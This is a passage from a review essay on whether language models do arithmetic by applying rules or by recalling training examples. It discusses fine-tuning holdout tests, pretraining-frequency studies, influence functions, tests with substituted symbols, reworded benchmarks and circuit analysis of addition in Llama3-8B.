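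Hu and colleagues reply that the model may have depended on cases they did not remove, or may have seen base-9 addition in pretraining. Both are possible. But if a hole in accuracy counts as evidence for reasoning from cases, and finding no hole only means that the experimenter removed the wrong cases, it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

The model's results on longer numbers provide a better argument. It solved 91.9 percent of four-digit sums, 74.1 percent of five-digit sums and 51.5 percent of six-digit sums. If its error rate per column had stayed constant, it would have solved about 88 percent of the six-digit sums, so what it had learned didn't extend properly to longer numbers. The hole also came back when the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so part of the model's ability was tied to the usual digits.

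GPT-3.5 did best on the removed sums. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch on base-9 sums of numbers up to 699, leaving out a square with sides of 300, or 18.5 percent of the table. It got 97.5 percent of the sums in the square right, compared with 99.98 percent after a random split. The errors cluster in the square, so Hu and colleagues count it as a hole. But the centre of the square is about 150 steps from the nearest training sum, and a model that relied on nearby training sums would have got most of the square wrong.

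GPT-2 and models trained from scratch depend strongly on neighbouring sums in the training set, but the most capable model tested, which is several generations old, depends on them only weakly.

### Training on the procedure itself

Hu and colleagues then tried to teach models the rule directly, with a method they call rule-following fine-tuning. Each training input contains a sum and a short Python program for adding digit by digit. The model is trained to work through the program, quoting each line before applying it and writing down how the variables change. For 59+13, it adds the last digits, 9 and 3, to the carry of 0 to get 12, records the 2, sets the carry to 1 and returns to the start of the loop.

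The training numbers had one to five digits, and the test numbers were longer. Llama-2-7B solved 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums, while the same model trained with scratchpads solved less than 40 percent. With only 100 training examples, GPT-3.5 stayed above 95 percent accuracy on sums of up to twelve digits. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one.

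The small number of examples is a little misleading, because GPT-3.5 could already add. It got 46.2 percent of fifteen-digit sums right when answering directly. The 100 examples probably made it more reliable at a familiar procedure rather than teaching it a new one. With the same data, davinci-002, a weaker and older OpenAI model, could only add numbers of up to eight digits. Llama-2-7B, also weaker, needed about 150,000 examples.

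Each example is also much longer than a plain sum. Even so, the content of the examples seems to matter more than their quantity. GPT-3.5 did worse with 5,000 scratchpad examples than with 100 rule-following ones. If both kinds came near the length limits that Hu and colleagues set for Llama-2, the 5,000 scratchpads contained about six times as much text as the 100 rule-following examples.

Removing the program from the input made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply when the output no longer quoted the lines of code. The benefit therefore came mainly from writing out each step with its reason, which the model can learn from examples. Hu and colleagues tested the method on longer numbers, not on a missing square, so it's unclear whether it would close the original holes.

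Shintani compared kinds of extra data more strictly by keeping the amount equal. A tiny GPT trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums got 92 percent of them right, but almost none when the same numbers had leading zeros, as in 049+007. Even after training on that layout, it failed on real three-digit sums because it treated the hundreds digit as a sign that a carry had occurred. Extra copies of familiar sums didn't help, while examples aimed at this error helped slightly. At a later stage, accuracy on sums with a carry into the hundreds was 41.6 percent with the control data and 70.0 percent with the same amount of data chosen to link the lower digits to the upper ones.

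A few relevant examples can also correct a failure that remains after training on thousands of others. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models of GPT-2's size on 10,000 single-digit problems in which no number was zero. The models then failed on problems with zero, but succeeded on problems with other digits when those were left out instead. Adding tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the models substantially, and models pretrained on text without arithmetic needed about half as many.

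Rule-following fine-tuning was less dependable on other tasks. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested it on twelve tasks, mostly programming exercises. They trained on problems of length 1 to 5 and tested on lengths up to 30. Accuracy fell as the problems grew longer, and on some tasks scratchpads or direct answers did better. Many errors came from repeating a loop too few times or never leaving it.

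Training first on 76 other rule-following tasks reduced these errors, and a 32-billion-parameter model then lost very little accuracy even at length 30. The researchers also compared models from different points in training, where later models had seen more examples and had more updates. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, both in training on many tasks and in fine-tuning on a single task.

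## How often numbers appear in pretraining text

Researchers can't remove every sum like 42+57 from the web text used to train a large model, but where that text is public, they can count how often numbers appear in it and compare the counts with the model's answers. In early studies, models did much better on common numbers than on rare ones, which looked like a sign of recall. Later studies, some of which trace answers to particular documents, suggest that recall matters more for facts than for simple mathematics.

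### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The largest, GPT-J-6B, has six billion parameters. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then had the models add and multiply numbers below 100 and convert units of time, with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt.

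GPT-J-6B correctly gave 432 for 24 × 18, but it answered 23 × 18 with 462 instead of 414. When each was multiplied by every number from 0 to 99, the model's average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for 23. 24 also appears more often in the Pile, the model's pretraining data. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on both.

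The performance gap measures this effect as the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. In the table, frequency means how often the two numbers, or the number and its unit, occur within five words of each other in the Pile.

| Task for GPT-J-6B | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 83.9 |
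| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 32.1 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 24.8 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 87.5 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 47.4 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 |

Even when only the frequency of a single factor anywhere in the text was counted, the gap was 69.2 points for multiplication with two examples. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap vanished once the model got every answer right. A gap can only appear while a model still makes mistakes, so its absence in a stronger model would not show that the model follows a rule. Current models rarely get two-digit multiplication wrong, so this test would reveal little about them.

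GPT-J-6B may have done better on problems with common numbers partly because it had memorised some of those problems whole. Its accuracy was higher on problems whose three numbers (both operands and the answer) often occur together in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues treated combinations with more than 85 percent accuracy as probably memorised and removed them. On the remaining problems, accuracy still depended strongly on how common the numbers were. This suggests that memorising whole problems is not the full explanation, but the cut-off is crude. It keeps any problem that the model recalls only half the time and removes any that it reliably solves by rule.

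### Why a frequency effect does not show retrieval

A model that multiplies by rule would also do worse on rare numbers if it recognized them less reliably. Suppose it identifies 24 correctly 90 percent of the time and 23 only 60 percent of the time, and multiplies perfectly after that. It would score about 30 percentage points higher on the 24 times table than on the 23 times table, even though it had memorized no products.

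There is some evidence that frequency affects how well models represent things. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to encode a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, in a simple linear form when pairs like France and Paris often occur together in the pretraining data. The paper is about facts, but something similar could well be true of numbers.

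Razeghi and colleagues gave two replies to this explanation. The first was that recognising numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that misreads 23 lacks the skill anyway. This is fair as a judgement of the model's ability, but it doesn't settle whether the model computes or recalls. The second was that even the rarest numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile. This is less convincing, because a model can learn little about the value of 23 from seeing it in a date or a page number.

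Their example supports them better. The wrong answer, 462, is not a multiple of 18 or 23, so the model can't simply have misread one factor as another whole number and then multiplied correctly. Checking all the wrong answers this way would give a rough idea of how many errors come from misreading.

Common numbers may also be easier to work with. Small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are frequent in text, and multiplying by them is easy with almost any method. Comparing neighbours such as 23 and 24 avoids much of this problem, but comparing the most and least frequent tenths of numbers does not. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and may have missed other factors.

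Razeghi and colleagues found higher accuracy on numbers that occurred more often, whereas the Manchester group found that accuracy fell above 2,000 examples per operation. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Razeghi and colleagues compared accuracy on different numbers within one trained model, and counted every mention of a number, whether or not it was part of a calculation. The Manchester group compared models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, and counted distinct worked problems. A model could do better on common numbers at every training set size and still get worse overall as the set grows.

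A simple associative memory could produce both effects, because repeating a pair strengthens it against interference from other pairs. But a model that applied a rule and had learned rare numbers poorly would also do better on common numbers, so we can't use that advantage to distinguish recall from rule use.

### Changing the frequencies

Researchers have to vary frequency to find out whether it causes an effect. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could name the country it has seen more often (France), always pick the country in a certain position in the question, or compare the areas and answer Brazil. The researchers trained small models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences comparing two countries. At each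 stage of training, they measured which of the three strategies best predicted the model's choices.

When the comparison sentences made up 0.1 percent of the text, the models first chose countries by frequency, then by position, and finally by area. At 0.01 percent they never moved on from position to area, and at 1 percent they switched directly from frequency to area. Making all countries about equally common in the text weakened the frequency phase and led to correct answers sooner, so the uneven frequencies helped cause the early mistakes. Choosing the more common country is a typical heuristic, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

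OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, went through the same phases in the same order without added comparison sentences. When comparing country areas, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never progressed beyond choosing by position, while the one with 32 billion began to choose by area after about 400 billion training tokens.

Even late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. A model can therefore show a frequency effect after it has mostly stopped relying on frequency, and this may have been true of GPT-J-6B.

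Chan and colleagues call the last phase the "correct algorithm", but they identify it only from the model's answers. If a comparison sentence takes about 20 tokens, 0.1 percent of their 1.1 billion training tokens is about 55,000 sentences, and 215 countries form only 23,005 pairs. The models could therefore have memorised many of the comparisons. Even a model that compares areas must first recall them.

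### Facts and reasoning compared

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied how closely a model's answers follow its pretraining text in different kinds of task. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers, such as "capital of France" and "Paris", and calculated what proportion of the pretraining documents containing the first phrase also contain the second. They measured memorisation as the rank correlation between these proportions and the probabilities the model gives to the answer phrases. They tested Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile.

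In all four tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, the larger models' performance rose with the number of matching phrase pairs. The memorisation measure was high only for trivia questions, where the correlation exceeded 0.35. It was lower for exam questions and not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics. Performance can therefore rise with frequency even where a model's probabilities show no sign of following the text. The researchers point out that more relevant data can also improve generalisation.

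The result for mathematics is weak, though. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems, which left few correct answers to explain, so the researchers had to score how closely the written reasoning resembled a reference solution. They also define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model answering at random would count as generalising well.

### Which documents influence an answer

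Counting phrases doesn't show which documents affected an answer. Influence functions try to estimate this by using the finished model to approximate how its answer would change if one document had been missing from training. Retraining without the document would measure this directly, but doing that for millions of documents would take too much compute.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and training minimises half the squared distance between that weight and the values 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their mean, 5. The 9 pulls the weight upwards with a strength of 9 − 5 = 4. Since it is one of three examples, the estimated effect of removing it is to lower the weight by 4/3, to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 actually gives 3. The estimate gets the direction right but understates the change, and in this model the error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

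For a language model, the formula is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L shows how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and ∇f shows how the log-probability of the answer changes. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss on the training data as a whole rises when the weights move from their trained values. A document has a large positive influence if counting it more heavily in training would make the answer much more likely. H is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced approximations that work for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

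*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its steps. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and linear equations. The researchers then ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each response.

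The table shows how often the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents often showed a method instead. The slope of the line through (3, 4) and (5, 10), for example, is (10 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 3. Documents that contained this formula, in text or code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval".

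The documents that show a method are the best evidence for this conclusion. A general formula for slopes doesn't contain the answer to any particular problem, so it probably wouldn't help a model that only retrieved solved examples.

The absence of answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence, because the sample may have contained few answers. Ruis and colleagues searched part of it and found a full answer to only 1 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though they found individual steps for 13. A fact such as 3 × 7 = 21 must also occur in many documents, so removing any one of them would hardly change a model, even one that recalls the product from memory. Influence functions estimate the effect of one document at a time, so they can miss this kind of recall. The models may have learned a general method for ordering the steps and still recall the small products within them, much as column addition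 combines a general procedure with 200 memorised cases.

The influence scores also cover the whole written solution, including its wording. Ruis and colleagues found that formatting explained part of the similarity between questions of the same type. Formatting probably doesn't explain most of the similarity, because questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same pattern.

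Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, which seems right. They also left out the fine-tuning data and calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers.

### How reliable influence estimates are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*). They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on examples from known categories, then checked whether the example with the highest estimated influence on a response came from the same category. When about 8 percent of the examples were harmful, the influence methods traced harmful responses to a harmful example at most 21 percent of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal representations succeeded at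 least 96 percent of the time.

On arithmetic problems, however, the influence methods were right 94 to 99 percent of the time. They also used different approximations from Ruis and colleagues. The test is imperfect, because an example from the same category as a response didn't necessarily cause it. Li and colleagues' more basic criticism is that influence functions measure changes in a model's weights, which need not match changes in its behaviour.

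Retraining provides a more direct test. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to study how models with about 67 million parameters learn 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it and trained the model again. This lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences did. For five patterns, they could also remove 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, which lowered accuracy less.

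The estimates therefore pick out groups of sentences that matter, and much of what these models learned about a pattern came from sentences that didn't contain it. But the experiment doesn't confirm the ranking of individual documents, and the models were tiny compared with those in Ruis and colleagues' study. That study included a similar check on fine-tuning data, in which removing the influential documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy more than removing random ones did.

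### Tracing written steps in open models

Researchers can also trace individual steps of a chain of thought when a model's training data is public. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on ordinary problems and on versions with less common numbers. The model's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent on school word problems, and from 89.8 to 39.3 percent on the calculations alone.

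Rarity can't fully explain the drop in performance, because the new versions were also harder. Some used larger numbers, so a 7 might become 13 × 7 + 11 = 102, and others used decimals or binary. A model that follows a rule but sometimes makes mistakes would also do worse on the new versions.

The researchers measured memorisation by comparing the model's ranking of the 20 most likely candidates for each token with how often each candidate follows the preceding words in a pretraining corpus. They calculated similar scores for associations with the question and with earlier steps. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on the rarer versions. Familiar word sequences seem to help the model when they suit the problem, but otherwise mislead it.

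For up to 67 percent of the wrong tokens, the strongest of the three associations was with the words just before. One of the three scores nearly always has to be the highest, so this doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67 percent of the errors. A more informative result is that on school word problems, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was a wrong one 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent by chance. Even so, continuing with a common word sequence is closer to a heuristic than to retrieving a particular training instance. The counts are also approximate, because they come from the Dolma 1.7 corpus, while OLMo 2 was pretrained mainly on a later mix.

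*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with a model's response. In one example, a model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. Its solution included a calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, which is 210, and this calculation appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have recalled the line, but it would have written the same thing if it had worked out the answer in standard notation. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that such matches caused the response.

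*Olmo 3* (2025) allows the same kind of tracing for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. An exact match would be just as ambiguous unless researchers also changed the numbers in the problem and checked whether the model still got the step right.

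## Addition with new symbols and reworded problems

Another way to test whether a model uses rules is to change how a problem looks without changing how to solve it. This doesn't require the training data, so it also works on commercial models whose developers keep that data secret. Column addition follows the same procedure whether the digits are 0 to 9 or ten letters, and 57+42 has the same answer as 42+57. If a model's accuracy depends on such details, it may have learned something narrower than the general rule.

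Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested several such changes on sums of whole numbers with up to 20 digits. They report that twelve leading models got 73.8 to 99.8 percent of ordinary sums right, but 7.5 percent or less when letters replaced the digits. They conclude that the models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule.

The 7.5 percent is actually the score of one strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several others did better:

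| Model | Trained to reason at length | Sums in digits | Sums in letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| The same Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Yes | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues prompted every model to work step by step, so the low scores don't come from making models answer at once. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at letter sums, but slightly worse at ordinary ones, after training on another model's written reasoning. The paper gives no letter scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, two of the best-known reasoning models of the time. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the jump to 56 percent suggests that the low scores are already out of date.

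### One sum in both forms

In the letter version, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9. The sum 1364+2638 then becomes dieh + aeir:

| Column | In digits | In letters |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4+8 = 12, write 2, carry 1 | h+r = da, write a, carry d |
| Tens | 6+3+1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | e+i+d = du, write u, carry d |
| Hundreds | 3+6+1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | i+e+d = du, write u, carry d |
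| Thousands | 1+2+1 = 4 | d+a+d = h |
| Answer | 4002 | huua |

The prompt contains a table of 55 additions, such as r + h = da, along with instructions for adding column by column and two worked examples. It doesn't include the digit each letter stands for. The table lists each pair in only one order, so a model that needs h + r has to look up r + h. A column with a carry takes two look-ups, because the table has no entries that add three letters.

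The letter version therefore tests more than addition, because the model also has to look up entries in an unfamiliar table, up to forty times for a 20-digit sum. It may also have trouble reading the letters, since a tokenizer could split "dieh" into "die" and "h", and the model would then have to work out which letter belongs to which column.

In one wrong answer that Yan and colleagues print, the model went through the columns in the right order but made mistakes in both the look-ups and the carrying. It started correctly with h + r = da. In the tens column it gave c + d as c, which amounts to 9 + 1 = 9, and then carried a letter although there was nothing to carry.

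### Frequent slips or no rule?

Accuracy at different lengths gives a better idea of what the models were doing. The second and third columns below show the scores Yan and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The last column shows what a model would score if it got each column of digits right 75 percent of the time, calculated at the middle length of each group.

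| Digits in each number | Sums in digits | Sums in letters | 75% per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| 4–6 | 79.0% | 24.3% | 23.7% |
| 7–9 | 73.6% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 10–12 | 72.3% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 68.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 60.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fit is very close. The scores look like those of a model that applies the procedure in the prompt and gets about one column in four wrong. Recall can hardly explain them, because such letter sums would almost never occur in training text. Guessing can't either, since a random five-letter answer would be right once in 100,000 times. Yan and colleagues also remark that the steady decline on letter sums looks more like an algorithm applied with errors than the results on ordinary sums do.

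The paper's figures for this model are inconsistent. Another of its tables gives 29.1 percent for the shortest letter sums and 0.07 percent for the next group, which would not fit a constant error rate. The close fit is therefore only suggestive, but it shows how a model with a low overall score (0.58 percent for letter sums here) could still be using a procedure that works fairly often on short sums.

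Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on sums that used other digits in place of the usual ones, for instance 1 for 0. Accuracy on the shortest sums was only 1.3 percent. The model's knowledge of the usual digits probably interfered, since it knew these symbols well and unfamiliar tokens therefore cannot be the reason. This is evidence that its small addition facts, such as 4+5 = 9, are tied to particular digits, but column addition depends on memorised facts like these anyway.

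The other test examined the effect of training. After fine-tuning on ordinary sums, the model got 97.2 percent of them right but none of the letter sums. Fine-tuning on letter sums instead raised its accuracy on them to 96.9 percent for numbers of one to three digits and 69.4 percent for four to six, but only 1.2 percent for ten to twelve. What the model learned from ordinary sums did not transfer to letters, and training on letter sums did not give it a method that worked at every length.

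### When models may translate the symbols first

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) removed several of these difficulties in *Semantic Deception*. Their prompts give the digit each symbol stands for, put a space between symbols and use numbers of only three to five digits. The model may answer in digits or in the new symbols. They also replaced the plus and equals signs and varied how misleading the symbols were. In the hardest version, the symbols form a question. For example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stands for 34825+6071=, and the correct response is 40896, not Paris.

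Each score in the table is the share of correct sums among 50 responses, from five sums repeated ten times:

| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
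| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got 94 and 100 percent here with meaningless symbols, compared with 9.6 and 16.1 percent in the test by Yan and colleagues. Keeping track of ten new symbols is therefore not too hard for these models. But the two tests don't measure quite the same thing, because a model with a dictionary can translate the problem into digits and add as usual. Its success shows that it can use a familiar skill on a disguised problem, but not that its method of adding is independent of the digits.

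The fall in the lower rows needs a different explanation, because the five sums and the task of translating them stay the same. Ordinary words should also be easier to read than random letters. The likely cause is interference from the words' usual meanings, which could disrupt the translation, the addition or both. Scoring the translated digits separately would help show which. The figures may be unreliable, because GPT-4o and R1 have exactly the same accuracy in every row but the first, which would be a surprising coincidence.

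Two of the four models, o1 and R1, were trained to reason at length. Only these two sometimes answered the question contained in the words instead of doing the sum, o1 in 6 percent of the hardest cases and R1 in 10 percent. De Leeuw and colleagues see this as a sign that written reasoning can make such interference worse. But o1 was also the most accurate model on the hardest version, so the experiment gives no reason to think that reasoning at length hurts in general.

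### Reversed sums, longer sums and stated rules

Yan and colleagues also tested whether models give the right answer to both A+B and B+A. In three small Llama and Qwen models, they found one order right and the other wrong in about 20 percent of 50,000 pairs. This sounds damning, but ordinary mistakes would produce a similar number. Qwen2.5-7B gets 83 percent of sums right. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the order of the numbers, it would get A+B right and B+A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14 percent, of pairs. The measured figure was 15 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 25 percent, and the measured figure was 27 percent. (If the counts include failures in either direction, chance alone would produce twice as many.)

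In a stricter version of the test, Yan and colleagues ran each sum ten times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counted the pairs for which the difference persisted in all ten runs. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs, or 3.5 percent. Neither random slips nor a procedure that treats the two numbers alike can explain these. Qwen2.5-72B had only 25, so the weakness varies a lot between models of about the same size.

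Yan and colleagues also compared accuracy across numbers of different lengths. If a model adds by rule, its accuracy should never rise with length, because each extra digit adds a chance of error. They report that many models did worse at four to six digits and then recovered at eight to ten. The recovery is hard to see in their detailed scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 95.1 percent at four digits to 79.2 percent at nine and stayed close to 79 percent until thirteen. The only sizeable rise was from 51.5 percent at 19 digits to 57.7 percent at 20.

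The plateau is still unexpected if the model has a constant error rate per column, so the model may handle different lengths differently. A real recovery in other models could have a simpler cause in tokenization, since some tokenizers split numbers into groups of up to three digits and some lengths divide into these groups more evenly than others.

Changing how a sum is presented can raise a model's accuracy as well as lower it. When Yan and colleagues put the same kind of sums into short everyday problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on five-digit numbers rose from 91.4 to 98.0 percent.

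Most surprisingly, models did worse when the prompt explained how to add, though some Llama models did slightly better with one of the three prompts that explained the rule. The size of the drop is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gave 81.2 percent. The revised version's abstract gives 29.49 percent, which is the result for Qwen2.5-7B alone, but its conclusion still gives "up to 81.2%".

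The explanation in the prompt may be part of the problem. In the first worked example, the model adds 1996 and 126 by columns, which already gives the digits 2, 1, 2 and 2. It then multiplies each digit by its place value and adds 2000 + 100 + 20 + 2 to get 2122. For a 20-digit number, this last step is a new and longer addition problem with many zeros to copy correctly. A model with its own reliable method could easily do worse by imitating this one. Having the models first explain addition in their own words usually did less harm. On the separate steps of adding digits and carrying, five of the six models tested improved or lost no more than about four points, but Qwen1.5-7B fell from about 47 to 8 percent. Hu and colleagues got much better results by training on explicit rules.

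### Other number bases

Before these tests with letters, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested addition in different number bases, which keeps the digits but changes when to carry. In base 9, 42+57 is 110, because 2+7 already makes a carry. GPT-4 solved nearly all two-digit sums in base ten but did much worse in other bases. When asked which number comes next in these bases, it usually answered correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions was not the main problem. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

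The result fits a model whose method of adding depends on how often it saw similar sums in training. It doesn't fit recall of whole sums very well, because GPT-4 still got a fair number of the unfamiliar ones right. Fine-tuning can also make a model reliable in an unfamiliar base, as Hu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 in base 9. Yan and colleagues show a 2025 model solving a competition problem, which was to find every base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model rewrote 17 and 97 as b + 7 and 9b + 7 and found the bases 21 and 49. This is translation again, since turning the problem into ordinary algebra meant the model never had to add in an unfamiliar base.

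### Rewritten school problems and leaked answers

Researchers can also check whether models have seen a test's questions before by writing new ones. GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, has been public since 2021, and copies of its questions and answers have spread across the web, so a high score could come partly from recall. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both. Recall had therefore raised some scores, but it could not account for the skill of the strongest models.

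GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Accuracy usually fell, and new numbers lowered it more than new names did. It fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that some of the fruit in the problem was small. Models often subtracted the number of small fruit from the total. That mistake looks less like retrieval than like a usually correct heuristic that every number in a school problem matters.

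This test is now largely too easy for current models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measures how consistent systems are when they answer the same GSM8K questions again. GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku were 99.3 to 99.8 percent consistent through the API and 95.2 to 98.3 percent consistent in their chat versions. A model that repeated the same mistakes would also score perfectly, so these figures don't measure accuracy, but they leave little room for the large swings seen in earlier models.

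### Easy questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated questions with rewritten ones. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers wrote the original questions themselves and keep 432 of the 544 private, which limits leakage.

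The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. When one correct answer per family was enough, all five scored 100 percent, which shows that they could do every kind of task, though not consistently.

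Random mistakes could produce a fall from about 97 to 86 percent even if the model isn't sensitive to wording. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61 percent. Someone who adds by rule and occasionally slips would show the same kind of gap. Testing whether a model depends on how a question is presented requires comparing how often it fails on a variant with how often it fails when the same question is repeated.

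Most of the errors also have little to do with rules or recall, since visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31 percent involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols.

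The choice of questions makes the models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Only 12 of the final questions test basic arithmetic, and another 32 test whether a model can manipulate symbols by a given rule while ignoring their meaning. Scores on these 44 questions would be more relevant to rule use than the overall result, but the questions form eleven families, so failing one family would lower a model's score by nine points.

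## What happens inside a model when it adds

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a network uses a rule or a good set of heuristics by tracing its calculation, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. This is harder in a model pretrained on general text, because the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. Researchers so far largely agree that such models don't look up whole sums, but they disagree about whether what the models do instead counts as an algorithm.

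### Finding the parts that do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to search for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and on an unrelated one, such as 21 + 17. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the output of a single component with its output from the second run. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered for the calculation.

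Most of the model contributes very little when it adds. Three attention heads (units that copy information between positions in the text) bring the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit of heads and layers with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In each of these feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

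### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly each one responded to every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many responded to simple patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number in an addition leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digits | The result of an addition has 5 as its tens digit |
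| Equal numbers | A number minus itself, for which the neuron raises the score of 0 |

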